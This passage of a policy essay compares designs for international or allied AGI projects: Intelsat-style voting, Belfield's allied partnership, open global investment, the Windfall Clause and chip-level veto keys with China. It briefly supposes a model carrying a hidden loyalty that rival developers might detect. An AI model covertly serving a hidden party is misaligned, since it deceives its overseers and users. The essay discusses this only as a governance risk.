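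The promise to renegotiate would also be riskier with AI. Intelsat's interim agreements lasted almost nine years. If an AI project gave the United States a decisive strategic advantage over a similar period, US allies could not force it to accept a smaller share of the votes. Forethought lists this as an unsolved problem. The allies have more to bargain with than in 1964, because the most advanced chips depend on TSMC's factories in Taiwan and ASML's machines from the Netherlands. But they would lose some of this leverage once the project had all the chips it needed, so they should insist on their voting rights before supplying the chips.

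### Who would own, vote and get access

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes a more specific design based on Intelsat. A small group of democratic countries would found a single project, ban the largest training runs outside it, and divide control over the computers and model weights among themselves. Voting shares would be based on ownership, and the United States would hold 52% of the votes. MacAskill thinks most of the benefits come from the project's monopoly on developing AGI and from limits on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship.

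In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield proposes a partnership between the American government, allied governments and the leading Western companies. The partners would start with a pilot project and invest more after each successful stage. In 2025 Bostrom proposed a third approach, "open global investment", which would leave development to one or more companies but encourage people and institutions around the world to buy their shares. Governments would regulate those companies and reduce the risk that a state would seize them.

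| Design | Who owns it | Who decides | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | An international authority | The authority, with no veto for violators | Countries with a licence for peaceful uses |
| Intelsat, 1964 | Member countries | Members by weighted vote, with an American majority | Members, including to technical data |
| Single international project | Founding democracies | Members by weighted vote, with 52% for the United States | Depends on what members agree to share |
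| US-led allied project | Governments and companies | Mainly the American government, after consulting partners | Partner countries, but not China |
| Open global investment | Shareholders in many countries | Company boards, under government rules | Depends on company policy and government rules |

Belfield ranks the allied project above both private and purely national projects on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding an arms race and resistance to misuse, but last on feasibility. These are his judgements, and several of them assume that the allies could restrain the United States. But he expects the allies to have no formal vote, because the United States would not risk being outvoted. They could object to a decision and, if that failed, leave the project.

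A member country would lose a lot by leaving. The computers would be in the United States under American guard, and manufacturers might eventually sell the newest chips only to the project. Belfield compares the arrangement with the F-35 fighter programme, in which partners' access depends on their contributions. The United States expelled Turkey from that programme in 2019 after Turkey bought a Russian air defence system. Turkey had helped to pay for the F-35 and made parts for it, but never received the jets it had ordered.

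Belfield considers either connecting all users to the project's own servers or transferring the weights to licensed organisations in each partner country. Transferring the weights would put an ally in a stronger position because it could keep using the model after a dispute, though it might not get the next one. Inspectors would have to check that no licence holder passed the weights on or trained the model to do something dangerous, and each site holding the weights would be another target for thieves.

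The American experts who drafted the report behind Baruch's plan wanted to spread the Authority's plants among different countries in a "strategic balance", so that no country would have them all if the agreement failed. Baruch kept this idea, but he warned that a government that seized a plant might build a bomb within 12 months, while one starting from nothing could take several years. Spreading facilities among members protects them from the strongest member, but gives each of them more opportunity to cheat.

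MacAskill's 52% would give the United States less control than Belfield expects it to demand, but still enough to win any ordinary vote. The other members' influence would therefore depend on which decisions needed a larger majority. If deciding who may use the strongest model needed only 51% of the vote, the United States could decide alone, even though its allies would own almost half the project.

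Open global investment would be easier to start, since the companies already exist and investors already buy shares in them. It could also keep several companies competing. But a country whose pension fund owned 1% of a company might still be unable to use the company's best model, even though the fund would receive 1% of the dividends. In June 2026, for example, owning part of Anthropic would not have helped a foreign investor use Fable 5. Small shareholders could also do very little if the company tried to seize power. Bostrom's model leaves that problem to regulation by the company's home government, perhaps through a partnership with the companies, so foreign shareholders would depend on a government they can't vote for.

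### One Western project or several

Belfield concedes that his project would concentrate power further by reducing the number of leading developers "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". Forethought has also asked whether the West should have one project or several. The answer depends partly on whether the companies compete mainly with each other or with China.

Suppose two American companies are one month apart and their nearest Chinese competitor is six months behind. If the leading company spends two months on extra safety tests, the other American company overtakes it. A merged project could spend up to six months on tests and stay ahead of China. But its managers might not use that time for safety, and the merger could alarm the Chinese government into racing harder, especially if the project denied China chips.

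A merger might also improve security. When Belfield wrote, no AI company met the standard for reliably stopping criminal gangs, let alone the intelligence service of a major state. A government could impose strict vetting and give the computers military-grade protection. If four companies each had a 5% chance of having their model weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 19%. A single project would be safer even if its chance of theft were 10%. But a successful thief would get the best technology in the West, and a project that included several governments would have more people to vet. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most damaging spy in the Manhattan Project, joined it as part of the British team.

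But merging would remove the rivals that might detect a hidden loyalty. If each of three competitors had an independent 30% chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one of them would notice is about 66%. After a merger, customers would have no other supplier, and a head of government who wanted to control advanced AI would have to take over only one organisation.

Foreign partners could replace some of these checks. They would know when the project planned a large training run and what tests it had passed, and Belfield thinks it would be hard to persuade several governments to join a secret attack. Their involvement protects better against an attack on another country than against abuse at home, because an allied official may see the training schedule but not know what the president asks the finished model.

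As a compromise, the companies might share only what makes them safer, such as a security service, common tests and an agreed limit on how fast they train stronger models, while remaining separate organisations. This would reduce the pressure to race if each company could verify that the others were keeping to the limit. They would still duplicate a lot of expensive work, and governments would have to allow an agreement that closely resembles a cartel. But if one company broke the limit or misused its model, the others would still exist, whereas it would be very difficult to recreate competitors after a merger. That seems a good reason not to merge unless the joint project has reliable limits on its leaders from the beginning.

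### Sharing income without sharing control

A company or country could also share what it earns from advanced AI while keeping all control over the technology. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits that were extraordinarily large relative to the world economy's output. A company should find it easier to sign before anyone knows which company will get rich, because it will probably never have to pay.

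As an illustration, suppose world output is $100 trillion a year and a company makes a profit of $2 trillion. It has agreed to these rates:

| Part of the profit | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| First $100 billion (up to 0.1% of world output) | 0% | $0 |
| Next $900 billion (up to 1%) | 1% | $9 billion |
| Remaining $1 trillion (above 1%) | 20% | $200 billion |

The company would pay $209 billion, or about 10% of its profit. That comes to about $26 for each of the world's eight billion people. If the payments followed population, a country of 50 million would receive $1.3 billion. The company would keep almost $1.8 trillion, which it could spend on more computers or lobbying.

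Higher rates would help the recipients more but would not give them control. A government that receives a payment can't decide who uses the company's strongest model or inspect what the company's staff do with it. If the company stops paying, the government has to rely on a court that the company may be able to ignore. The company could also delay the payments legally by spending its income on research, which would lower its profit and extend its lead. If the government buys AI services with the money, some of it goes back to the company.

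Windfall payments also would not replace the influence that people have while the economy needs their work. A company that stopped paying would lose only its reputation. Regular payments could make a country more dependent on the company if its government cut taxes and came to need the money for schools and pensions.

Later writers have treated benefit sharing more as a bargain between states. Belfield suggests modeling it on the Nagoya Protocol, which lets countries require a share of the benefits when others use their plants and other genetic resources. People in poorer countries have similarly contributed text and other data to AI training. Their governments could also offer to stop criminals from misusing AI on their territory, which would protect rich countries too. Belfield leaves open how much bargaining power this would give them. Companies have already collected much of the data,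 so withholding it now would be a weak threat.

Forethought's Intelsat report argues for sharing benefits with countries outside a joint project, partly to preserve stability, since a nuclear-armed country might do something desperate if it expected the members to become overwhelmingly powerful. The report also recommends sharing benefits among different groups inside each member country, so that one government agency can't dominate the rest. Money alone would serve neither purpose well. A country that fears attack would be safer with defensive tools it can run itself, as would a parliament that fears its own executive with access to the AI advisers the executive uses.

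### Agreements with an excluded rival

Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because of the risk of espionage. He thinks that if China could not win the race, it would have to accept American dominance, reach an agreement or threaten the project. The threats could include cyberattacks or even military strikes, so the project's members would have a strong interest in an agreement.

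The United States and China can agree on some dangers of AI without accepting inspectors or revealing their models. In November 2024, for example, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. An agreement that limited how powerful each side's AI could become would be more like the Baruch Plan, because each government would want proof that the other was complying before slowing its own development.

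A joint project would already have to tell its members when a training run would start, how long it would last and how many chips it would use. Belfield suggests giving China some of the same information, along with edited results of safety tests. China would then know more about upcoming models without receiving the weights. But it would still have to trust that the project had declared all its computers, and the United States would want similar information about Chinese data centres. Publishing the locations and capacity of data centres would reassure both sides, but it would also help each side identify targets for sabotage.

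Belfield also describes a veto built into the chips, which would start a large training run only after every party had approved it with its own cryptographic key. If China held a key, it would have its own veto from the first day instead of waiting for a final stage, and it would not need the Security Council to stop the project. The same method could give allies in a joint project a vote that Washington might otherwise refuse them.

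Chip makers would first have to develop locks that a government can't remove from machines in its own territory. The parties would also have to replace or account for the millions of chips that have no such lock. Even then, the keys would control only the training of new models. A country that had already trained a very powerful model could keep using it, and the others would need a separate agreement about who gets access to it.
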